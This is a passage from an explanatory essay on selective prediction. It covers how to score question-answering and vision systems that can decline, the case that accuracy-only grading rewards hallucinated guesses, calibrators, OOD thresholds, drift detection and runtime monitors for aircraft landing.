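| Right answers and correct refusals, as a share of all questions | 60/100 = 60% | 78/100 = 78% |
| Right answers, as a share of answered questions | 60/100 = 60% | 53/65 = 81.5% |
| One point per right answer, minus one per wrong answer | 60 − 40 = 20 | 53 − 12 = 41 |

B could be A with a detector in front of it, which would have removed 35 of A's answers, 7 right and 28 wrong. The first measure reflects only the loss of the 7 right answers. A benchmark without unanswerable questions reports this measure as plain accuracy, and a detector can never raise it.

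The second measure depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If each system's rates on answerable and unanswerable questions stayed the same, A would score higher than B once fewer than about 11% of the questions were unanswerable. A system can score 100% on the third measure, which is one minus selective risk, by answering a single easy question and declining the other 99. That system gets only one point on the fourth measure, but this measure weights the harm of a wrong answer the same as the benefit of a right one. If a wrong answer loses *c* points instead, A scores 60 − 40*c* and B scores 53 − 12*c*, so B scores higher only if *c* is greater than 0.25.

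### When is a guess worth making?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A system whose answer has a probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) points from answering. This is more than zero if

*q* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

Answering is therefore worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With *c* = 0.25 the threshold is 20%. The two systems tie at that penalty because 20% of the 35 answers B withheld were right.

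If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*c*, then adding *c* to each score and dividing by 1 + *c* changes them to 1, *c*/(1 + *c*) and 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore equivalent to the reward for declining that Arora and colleagues used in training, and the rule for when to decline is Chow's rule with rescaled scores.

SQuAD 2.0 counts a refusal as correct when the question is unanswerable. If *q* is the probability that the system's best answer is right and *u* is the probability that the question is unanswerable, answering earns *q* on average and declining earns *u*, so the system should answer whenever *q* > *u*. Suppose a question about an obscure date has a 10% chance of being unanswerable and the system's best guess has a 15% chance of being right. The system should then guess, although it will be wrong 85% of the time. It earns no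 credit for declining a question that has an answer it doesn't know.

### Does ordinary grading reward guessing?

Most tests of language models set *c* to zero, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options then earns a quarter of a point on average. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently.

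Their argument starts with a proof that declining is never the best response under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. There are finitely many plausible responses and one of them is right, so at least one has a positive chance of earning the point. The proof assumes that every question has a right answer other than "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, every response earns zero, so guessing only ties with declining. But a model can rarely rule out that a question has an answer, and unless it can, guessing has the higher expected score.

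Developers use test scores to choose their data, methods and models, so the grading influences how the models behave. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade responses only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still rate lower than a fair response containing invented facts. They conclude that adding another test for invented facts won't be enough, because a model that declines when unsure would do better on that test but worse on most of the others.

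Improving accuracy will not eliminate the problem, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the argument. It argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable regardless of a model's size or ability to search.

The effect of grading on model behavior is harder to establish than the proof. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that changing a benchmark's scoring changes what a model learns only if the benchmark is also used as training data. Otherwise, scoring can affect models only through developers' decisions, and developers can also value other things. For instance, they can directly reward declining to answer during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and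 wrong answers.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. For example, they might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If mistakes had no penalty, they would tell it to make its best guess. They would apply this to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which grades software patches.

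In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question that states its penalty for wrong answers an open rubric. A fixed penalty can't suit every question, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. If the question states the penalty, evaluators don't have to agree on how much harm a wrong answer does, and they can test the same model at several penalties.

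They tried this with four models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce wrong answers. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they aren't, the system declines to answer. The table shows results for questions that don't mention the scoring. The shares are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1, so rounding may shift them by about a point.

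| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the check raised every model's score.

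The table also shows how much declining can distort a comparison between models. GPT-5 was 12 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5. When the question included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5 scored 50% and Claude 46%, so about two thirds of the gap came from Claude declining more often. Kalai and colleagues report a similar case. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. When the models were told how answers would be scored, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than o4-mini.

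Two of their conclusions go further than the experiment supports. They report that with open rubrics the check helped at every penalty, including zero, where it raised Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 73%. At zero, however, when the two answers disagreed, the system had the model pick the better one instead of declining. The gain shows that two attempts are better than one, but not that a system can decline questions without losing accuracy. They also write that evaluation keeps language models "always in exam mode", but Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions without any instruction to do so. The large differences between developers on BullshitBench likewise suggest that accuracy tests leave developers considerable freedom in how their models behave.

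The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. A system that declined every question would have scored zero. A model that estimated its chances accurately and applied the rule could not expect a negative score, so these models were overconfident, ignored the rule to some extent, or both. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models the same way, using prompts that set the penalty as high as 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 99%.

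Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An open rubric therefore measures whether a model can adjust to stated stakes, while a question without one is closer to ordinary use. Their three outcomes also omit hedged responses such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than either an unqualified answer or a refusal.

Benchmarks have been slow to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, examines four and finds that none gives credit for declining, so an appropriate refusal scores the same as a failure. Some newer tests subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

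### Questions from unfamiliar sources

A system can also decline answerable questions that it would probably get wrong. This matters most when people ask questions unlike those in its training data. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a BERT model on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on mixtures of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other collections, such as news articles or trivia. All the questions were answerable, so the test measures failure prediction on a partly OOD set. A system that rejected every unfamiliar question would lose many right answers.

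The obvious confidence score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but not low enough to reflect how often the model got them wrong. Suppose answers with an MSP of 0.8 are right 85% of the time on SQuAD and 55% of the time on trivia. A threshold of 0.8 is then too strict for the SQuAD half of the test and too lenient for the trivia half, and no other single threshold suits both.

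Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether the first model's answer was right. The calibrator was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities. Its training data consisted of 1,600 SQuAD questions the first model hadn't seen and 1,600 questions from one of the other collections. This collection was always different from the one in the test, so the calibrator hadn't been trained on the kind of unfamiliar question it would be tested on.

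The table shows the largest share of questions each method could answer while keeping its accuracy on the questions it answered at 80% or 90%. The figures are averages over all 20 pairs of known and unknown collections.

| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP, with the known collection added to the model's own training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
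| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, trained on SQuAD and the known collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Mean probability over 30 runs with random units switched off | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect ranking of the model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row implies that the model was right on about 60% of all questions. A perfect ranking puts every right answer first and then adds wrong ones until they make up 20% of the answers given. It answered 74.9% of the questions, and 80% of 74.9% is about 60%. At 80% accuracy, the MSP kept 64% of these right answers and the best calibrator kept 75%.

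Training the calibrator on SQuAD alone, without any unfamiliar questions, produced 5.4 points of its 7.8-point advantage over the MSP. Averaging 30 runs of the original model worked slightly better still and needed no calibrator, but it takes 30 times as much computation and requires access to the model's internals.

*Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering* (Kamath, 2020), a longer account of the work, reports that the calibrator's advantage was largest when the test mixed both kinds of question. When all questions come from one source, a single threshold can suit them even if the probabilities are too high. Passage length was an important feature, perhaps because it helps indicate which collection a question came from. Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes were grading errors, because the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer and marked some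 acceptable answers wrong.

### Declining questions about pictures

Researchers later tested visual question answering the same way, with much stricter targets. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* that models with more than 70% accuracy on VQAv2 could answer less than 7.5% of its questions when they used softmax scores to choose which questions to decline and at most 1% of the answers they gave could be wrong.

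They proposed a measure called effective reliability, written Φ*c*, which is the average score over all questions. The system gets its normal accuracy score on a question if its answer is at least partly right, −*c* if the answer is entirely wrong, and 0 if it declines. VQAv2 gives partial credit when only some annotators agree with an answer, so the *c*/(1 + *c*) rule is exact only for answers that are either fully right or fully wrong. The builder chooses the threshold on separate questions and keeps it fixed for the test, whereas the threshold for 80% accuracy in the previous table depends on the test answers.

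With *c* = 10, a wrong answer counts ten times as much as a right one, and system A from the opening example averages −3.4 while system B averages −0.67. B is much better than A, but both are worse than declining every question, so a user who weighs answers this way should use neither.

*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) improved the selector, the part of the system that decides when to decline. Like Kamath's calibrator, the selector learns to predict whether an answer is right. It can't learn this well from questions the answering model was trained on, because the model gets too many of them right. The method therefore splits the training data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on all the others. Each model then answers the questions in the part it hasn't seen, and the selector is trained to predict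 which of these answers are right. The final answering model can still learn from all the data.

The table compares two models on VQAv2. The earlier selector learns from questions held back from the answering model. The last three columns give effective reliability, multiplied by 100.

| Model and selector | Accuracy | Answered at 1% risk | *c* = 1 | *c* = 10 | *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
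| CLIP-ViL, softmax | 70.0% | 5.0% | 54.7 | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CLIP-ViL, earlier selector | 70.0% | 15.8% | 55.4 | 25.8 | 8.7 |
| CLIP-ViL, new selector | 70.7% | 18.4% | 56.5 | 26.5 | 9.7 |
| OFA-Large, softmax | 77.5% | 20.6% | 66.7 | 36.1 | 8.2 |
| OFA-Large, earlier selector | 77.5% | 30.9% | 67.3 | 41.4 | 17.6 |
| OFA-Large, new selector | 77.8% | 32.9% | 68.0 | 42.8 | 18.8 |

The choice of selector makes little difference when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, but when the penalty is 100 points, a learned selector more than doubles the score. Most of the doubling that Dancette and colleagues emphasize, from the previous best of 15.8% to their 32.9%, comes from the larger answering model, since OFA-Large reached 30.9% with the earlier selector.

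The share of questions answered at 1% risk can also change a lot when accuracy barely changes. A smaller model, OFA-Base, answered 3.5% of the questions with the softmax, and 14.9% after training on more data, although its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The test has about 106,000 questions, so 3.5% is roughly 3,700, and a 1% risk allows the equivalent of 37 wrong answers among them. A few dozen confident mistakes can therefore determine the share answered. Effective reliability with *c* = 100 was steadier, rising only from 6.8 to 7.3.

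Dancette and colleagues then mixed in questions from AdVQA, whose writers tried to find questions that existing models get wrong. When one question in ten came from AdVQA, systems that relied on the softmax could answer less than 5% of the questions at 1% risk, while the new selector could answer 25.4%. Neither adding features from OOD detectors nor adding known OOD questions to the training data improved on a selector trained only on ordinary questions. In Kamath's experiments, adding known OOD questions helped by only 2.4 points.

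### What does a benchmark need to publish?

To compare two systems that decline at different rates, a reader needs five counts for each:

| System | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: answered | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 53 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 25 |

A reader can use these to compute all four opening measures, apply a different penalty, or estimate the results for a different share of unanswerable questions. If only 5% of a user's questions were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, A would get 81 right and 19 wrong out of 100, and B would get 72 right and 10 wrong. With a penalty of 1, A would lead with about 63 points to B's 62, although B scored twice as high as A on the original test.

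The counts describe each system at one setting, so they reflect both how well it recognizes its mistakes and how cautious it is. If A had declined 35 questions at random, it would have had about 39 right answers and 26 wrong ones. B did much better, with 53 right and 12 wrong, so it had some success in choosing which questions to decline. But A might choose even better if it were allowed to decline. Arora and colleagues call one method superior to another only if it has more successes without more errors, or fewer errors without fewer successes. By this standard, neither A nor B is superior, because A has more right answers and B has fewer wrong ones.

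A benchmark can publish the counts at several thresholds so that readers can compare systems at the same coverage. For a model that declines in its own words, the benchmark can repeat the test with several stated penalties. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) similarly treats lower coverage as a failure only when it also reports the risk.

Readers also need the exact prompt and the rule for deciding which responses count as declining, because adding one instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%.

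Reports should also state what each percentage is a percentage of. According to Live in the Future, a technology site, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 37% of all questions and declined to answer 6%. By that definition, system A, which answered 40% of the questions wrong, has a hallucination rate of 100%, and system B, which answered 12% wrong, has a rate of 26%.

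## How should the threshold be set, and what does it do in use?

Suppose a detector rejects 95% of invalid inputs and 5% of valid ones. Whether most of its rejections are correct depends on what share of the inputs are invalid. The table gives the counts for 10,000 inputs when 1% are invalid and when 28% are, about the share in VizWiz.

| | 1% invalid | 28% invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, rejected | 95 | 2,660 |
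| Invalid, accepted | 5 | 140 |
| Valid, rejected | 495 | 360 |
| Valid, accepted | 9,405 | 6,840 |
| Justified rejections | 95 of 590 (16%) | 2,660 of 3,020 (88%) |

The detector, its threshold and its AUROC are the same in both columns, but a message such as "your photograph can't be used" would usually be false in the first column and true in the second.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold also depends on the share of invalid inputs. Suppose accepting an invalid input costs ten times as much as rejecting a valid one, and ignore the model's own mistakes on valid inputs. A builder can choose between three settings of the same detector:

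| Setting | Invalid rejected | Valid rejected | Cost at 1% invalid | Cost at 28% invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 28,000 |
| Lenient | 80% | 1% | 299 | 5,672 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 545 | 1,760 |
| Strict | 99% | 20% | 1,990 | 1,720 |

At 1%, the lenient setting has the lowest loss, and the strict one is worse than having no detector. At 28%, the strict setting has a slightly lower loss than the middle one. This is the reasoning behind Chow's rule, applied to a whole stream of inputs.

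A builder can rarely fill in such a table, because the second column requires examples of the invalid inputs the system will receive. A common shortcut is to set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of valid inputs. This requires only valid examples, but it leaves the number of false accepts unknown. The alternative is to collect example outliers and choose the threshold that works best on a mixture of these and valid inputs.

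Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much it helps to know what kind of difficult input is coming. The setup is largely that of Guérin and colleagues. Detectors have to reject wrong answers, and two networks for each of the same three image collections face nine threats, which are new classes, altered pictures or adversarial attacks. With four detectors (the MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box), this makes 216 cases. For each case, Dang and colleagues chose the threshold using four different sets of pictures:

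- in-distribution pictures only
- in-distribution pictures and examples of the threat in the test
- in-distribution pictures and examples of the other eight threats
- all of these

They first looked for the threshold with the highest F1, but in 116 of 864 experiments this threshold rejected every test picture. F1 can reward this when wrong answers dominate the tuning set. If 80% of the answers in the set are wrong, rejecting everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. Dang and colleagues therefore either balanced the two kinds of answer before computing F1 or used the g-mean:

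g-mean = √(share of wrong answers rejected × share of right answers accepted)

The g-mean is zero for a detector that rejects everything.

Tuning on examples of the actual threat gave the best thresholds, but adding them made no significant difference when the tuning set already included the other eight threats. A builder who didn't know the threat did best by using only in-distribution pictures and the g-mean. Assorted outliers gave no net benefit for setting a threshold, although a broad collection of them had helped when training the network with outlier exposure.

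These conclusions come from comparing ranks across the 216 cases, so they show which approach tends to win but not by how much. Dang and colleagues give full figures for one case, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the Mahalanobis distance as its detector and one of the attacks as the threat. With the g-mean, the thresholds gave these results:

| Pictures used for tuning | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | g-mean |
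|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution only | 90.9% | 68.1% | 0.787 |
| In-distribution and this attack | 87.9% | 71.3% | 0.791 |
| In-distribution and other threats | 61.3% | 84.3% | 0.719 |

The AUROC is 0.85 in every row because only the threshold changes. Knowing the attack barely helped here, even though Dang and colleagues chose a case where the approaches differed a lot. They suspect that in-distribution images did unusually well because the attack barely changes how images look.

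Dang and colleagues also found that a threshold tuned with the g-mean beat the 95% rule on both F1 and the g-mean. That doesn't make it better for every system, because the g-mean doesn't depend on how rare wrong answers are. Suppose 500 of a system's 10,000 answers are wrong. With the threshold in the second row, the detector would reject 440 wrong answers and about 2,730 right ones, so only 14% of its rejections would be justified. A threshold that keeps 95% of right answers would reject 475 right answers.

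### Noticing that the mix has changed

A threshold that suits a system today may not suit it next year, and users don't label their inputs as valid or invalid. The simplest warning sign is the rejection rate. For the detector in the first example, if a share π of inputs is invalid, the rejection rate is

*r* = 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.90π

An operator who sees 14% of inputs rejected can therefore estimate that 10% are invalid, provided the detector's two rates haven't changed. Small samples make this difficult. If the share of invalid inputs rises from 1% to 5%, the expected number of rejections in a batch of 100 rises from 5.9 to 9.5, but the actual number often varies by two or three by chance. In a batch of 2,000, the expected number rises from 118 to 190, which is easy to detect.

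Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*, looked for methods that detect such a change quickly by using all the scores in a batch. Tracking the average MSP is an obvious start, but the scores can spread out while their average stays the same. One of their methods therefore approximates the scores by a normal distribution and measures how far it is from a reference distribution. If the batch has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

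KL = log(*s*/σ) + (σ² + (μ − *m*)²)/(2*s*²) − 1/2

Suppose the mean score stays at 0.8 but the standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The mean doesn't reflect this change, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.22. Because scores can't exceed 1, Jafarzadeh and colleagues fit a normal distribution cut off at 1.

They applied this method to the MSP and to scores from the extreme value machine, a classifier that uses distances from training examples to estimate whether a picture belongs to any known class. Another method averaged only how far the most unfamiliar pictures exceeded a cutoff. It raised an alarm if this average was higher than expected from the normal share of unknown pictures.

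The known pictures in the tests came from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the unknown ones came from 166 classes in an older version of ImageNet. A person had checked that these classes didn't overlap with the known ones. Each test was a sequence of 4,000 pictures. In the first half, 1% were unknown, and in the second half the share was set from 2% to 25%. Each of these 24 shares had 10,000 tests, and the methods usually processed the pictures in batches of 100.

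All the new methods detected the change much more often than the average MSP did, and they differed little from one another with batches of 100. With batches of 20 or 25, the extreme value machine's scores worked better than the MSP. When Jafarzadeh and colleagues set the alarm so that it never went off before the change, even the best method missed it in 5.68% of tests. Some alarms came late even when a quarter of the pictures were unknown, because many unknown pictures had the same scores as known ones.

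In these tests, only the share of unknown pictures changed, and it changed all at once. In use, a dirty lens or a run of difficult but valid pictures could also shift the scores. An alarm is a good reason to have people label a sample of recent inputs, but it doesn't by itself justify changing the threshold.

### What happens to a rejected input?

Suppose a blind person photographs a medicine box and asks for the expiry date, and the detector rejects the photograph. The system could pass it to a larger model, ask for a better photograph, or send it to a person. Which of these helps depends on why the question is still unanswered. A larger model might read blurred print, but not a date on the other side of the box.

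A fallback model also receives a higher proportion of invalid inputs than the original model. In the example with 1% invalid inputs, it would get the 495 rejected valid inputs and the 95 rejected invalid ones. Even if it answered 90% of the valid inputs correctly, it would give about 50 wrong answers to valid inputs and 95 to invalid ones, so about a quarter of its answers would be wrong. It therefore needs its own detector or a way to abstain.

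Asking for another photograph works only if the user knows what to change. A score below a threshold doesn't indicate whether to ask the user to "turn the box over" or "move closer". The reason codes in Tripathi's benchmark address this problem. They matter most when the detector wrongly rejects a valid photograph, because a user who takes the same photograph again will probably get the same rejection.

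People can often explain what is wrong, but their time is limited. If each case takes two minutes, three reviewers working eight hours each could handle 720 cases a day. They could keep up with the 590 daily rejections in the first example, but with the 3,020 in the second, their backlog would grow by 2,300 cases a day. The operator could loosen the threshold until the reviewers can keep up, but the system would then accept more invalid inputs at a time when more of them are arriving.

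Sending a case to a person doesn't guarantee a good decision. In the model of human review in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the reviewer doesn't see the prediction when the system's uncertainty is above the threshold, so decisions on these inputs are only as good as the reviewer's own judgment.

Some systems can't wait for a person to review a rejected input. A warehouse robot that doesn't recognize what is in front of it can stop, because standing still is usually safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its designers have to plan what the crew or another instrument will do when a camera system rejects its input.

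### Unequal rejection

Letting a classifier abstain can also widen the gaps in accuracy between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows. Such gaps can arise when a classifier relies on a cue that usually, but not always, goes with the right label.

Suppose a classifier relies partly on grass to recognize cows. For a cow on a beach, the background speaks against the right label, so the classifier may be hesitant when it is right and confident when it is wrong. Rejecting low-confidence pictures could then have this effect:

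| | 1,000 cows on grass | 1,000 cows on beaches |
|---|---|---|
| Right before rejection | 900 (90%) | 600 (60%) |
| Right answers rejected | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 70 | 100 |
| Right among accepted | 850 of 880 (97%) | 400 of 700 (57%) |

The detector improves overall accuracy from 75% to 79%, but accuracy falls for images of cows on beaches. The system also rejects 30% of those images, compared with 12% of images of cows on grass. If the two groups were patients from two hospitals, one hospital would be better off without the detector, even though overall accuracy improved.

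The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that a model's accuracy when it never abstains strongly indicates how large the disparity will be. As a remedy, it describes reducing the gap before adding a detector, using a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group.

*Unequal Uncertainty* points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so people in these groups more often have their cases decided by a human without the model's help. This may help them if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on their cases, and harm them if not. An operator can find out which only by counting each group's errors and rejections separately, including the outcomes after review.

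### When one module feeds another

In a larger system, an invalid input can cause errors far from where it entered. In *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran more than 700 experimental configurations on four systems. The systems steer a car, track objects in video, transcribe speech and book hotels through conversation. The researchers corrupted the inputs in five ways at three strengths, for example with blur, background noise or spelling mistakes.

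The conversation system uses separate modules to identify what the user wants, track the conversation, choose an action and write the reply. The best version completed 70.5% of its tasks on clean text. This fell to 47.5%, then 20.6%, then 3.2% as Wang and colleagues swapped letters in more of the words.

The decision module receives only a summary from the modules before it, not the misspelled words, and that summary can look normal even when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that mild letter swapping raised the OOD score based on Mahalanobis distance 97% of the time in the first module, but only 45% of the time in the decision module. A score based on the estimated density of the training features rose 89% of the time in the decision module.

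Mild noise raised the density score practically every time in the object tracker's module for finding objects, but only 6% of the time in the module that follows them from frame to frame. In the second module, a threshold on the score would have rejected clean video more often than noisy video. A builder therefore has to test a detector on every module that will use it.

The steering system averages the outputs of three networks. On clean pictures, the average had a lower error than any of the three. With strong motion blur, the networks had errors of 0.104, 0.183 and 0.233, and their average had an error of 0.143. Leaving out the two worse networks would have cut the system's error by more than a quarter.

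Wang and colleagues also found that the scores in some modules correlated strongly with errors in the final output, while those in others did not. Using simple combinations of OOD and uncertainty scores to reject outputs improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%, but any such gain has to be weighed against the number of outputs the system rejects.

### Landing an aircraft

Vision-based landing brings several of these problems together. A camera photographs the runway during the approach, and a network locates it in the picture so that the system can work out the aircraft's position. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, placed three detectors, which engineers call monitors, around such a network:

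1. The operating-conditions monitor uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft is where the designers intended the system to work. For example, the aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll by more than 10 degrees. The designers also require clear daylight, but the test data contained no weather information, so the monitor couldn't check this.
2. The OOD monitor measures four properties of the picture: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges. It rejects the picture if any of these is extreme compared with the training pictures.
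3. The model-error monitor applies Outside-the-Box to the network's internal values for a detected runway, using only correct detections as training examples.

The first two monitors can reject a picture before the network processes it, while the third needs the network's output. Dario and colleagues tested them on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately, or reported one that wasn't there. The last column of the table is calculated from their published shares.

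| Monitors | Wrong and accepted | Right but rejected | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model errors | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model errors | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors stopped about half of the wrong answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because each one adds to the total errors stopped. But the monitors rejected 41% of all pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have stopped about 41% of the errors. The remaining answers were only slightly more reliable than before. Most of this improvement came from the model-error monitor, while the other two did little better than chance at picking out wrong answers.

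Operating conditions are worth checking for reasons other than predicting errors. A correct answer outside these conditions may be luck, and the designers never claimed that the system would work there. Still, a system is of limited use if its monitor rejects 31% of its pictures when the system has the right answer. Dario and colleagues agree that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

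After rejecting a picture, the system could wait for the next one. But consecutive pictures of the same runway look alike, so whatever caused the first rejection will often cause the next. Five rejections in a row would therefore probably occur more often than the roughly 1% of the time expected if rejections were independent.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the pictures. With medium defocus blur, the OOD monitor stopped every wrong answer by rejecting every picture, including the 58% that the network got right. With medium frosted blur, which resembles looking through frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39 of every 100 pictures, and the OOD monitor stopped only 6 of those errors. Frosted blur may change the four measured properties less than defocus blur does. At the highest level of noise, the network was wrong on 82 of every 100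 pictures, and the model-error monitor stopped only 5 of those errors.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, built a monitor for a model's internal representation of the situation. In its guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls for monitoring this representation as well as the model's input and output. Their network locates the four corners of the runway. They broke its internal activations down into 512 recurring patterns, about eight of which combine to describe each small patch of a picture.

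Valentin and colleagues then separated patterns related to the task from those related to appearance. The training pictures came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. A pattern that appeared about equally often in all four was more likely to represent something like a runway edge, while one concentrated in a single source was more likely to represent that source's colors or textures. By their measure, about 82% of the network's reliance was on task-related patterns.

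The monitor estimates the probability that the network has found what it needs:

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*b* + β₁*a*₁ + … + β₅₁₂*a*₅₁₂)))

Here *a*ⱼ is 1 if pattern *j* is present and 0 if not. The constant *b* can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative, so the monitor rejects a picture unless enough relevant patterns are present. For example, if *b* is −3 and each relevant pattern has a weight of 2, *p* is 5% with no patterns, 27% with one and 95% with three.

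Using only 34 of the patterns, the monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.96 at distinguishing pictures containing the runway from other parts of the same photographs that showed none of its corners. The pictures without corners were plainly invalid inputs, so this test doesn't show whether the monitor can detect an inaccurate answer when the runway is in view. Valentin and colleagues call their method out-of-model-scope detection. They consider an input out of scope when the network's activations lack the features it relies on, whereas Guérin and colleagues consider it out of scope when the network's answer is wrong.

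During landing, an error of more than two pixels in locating the runway's corners can put the estimated position off by hundreds of meters. The network's median error on test pictures was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because some errors were much larger. In the pictures with large errors, the network may have found the runway but misplaced its corners.

Both landing studies used simulated or satellite images, and neither tested a monitor in flight. The studies of thresholds, changing inputs and connected modules used benchmark data, with threats or corruptions that the researchers chose. These results can help a builder decide what to test, but rejection rates and reviewer workload have to be measured on the system's own inputs.
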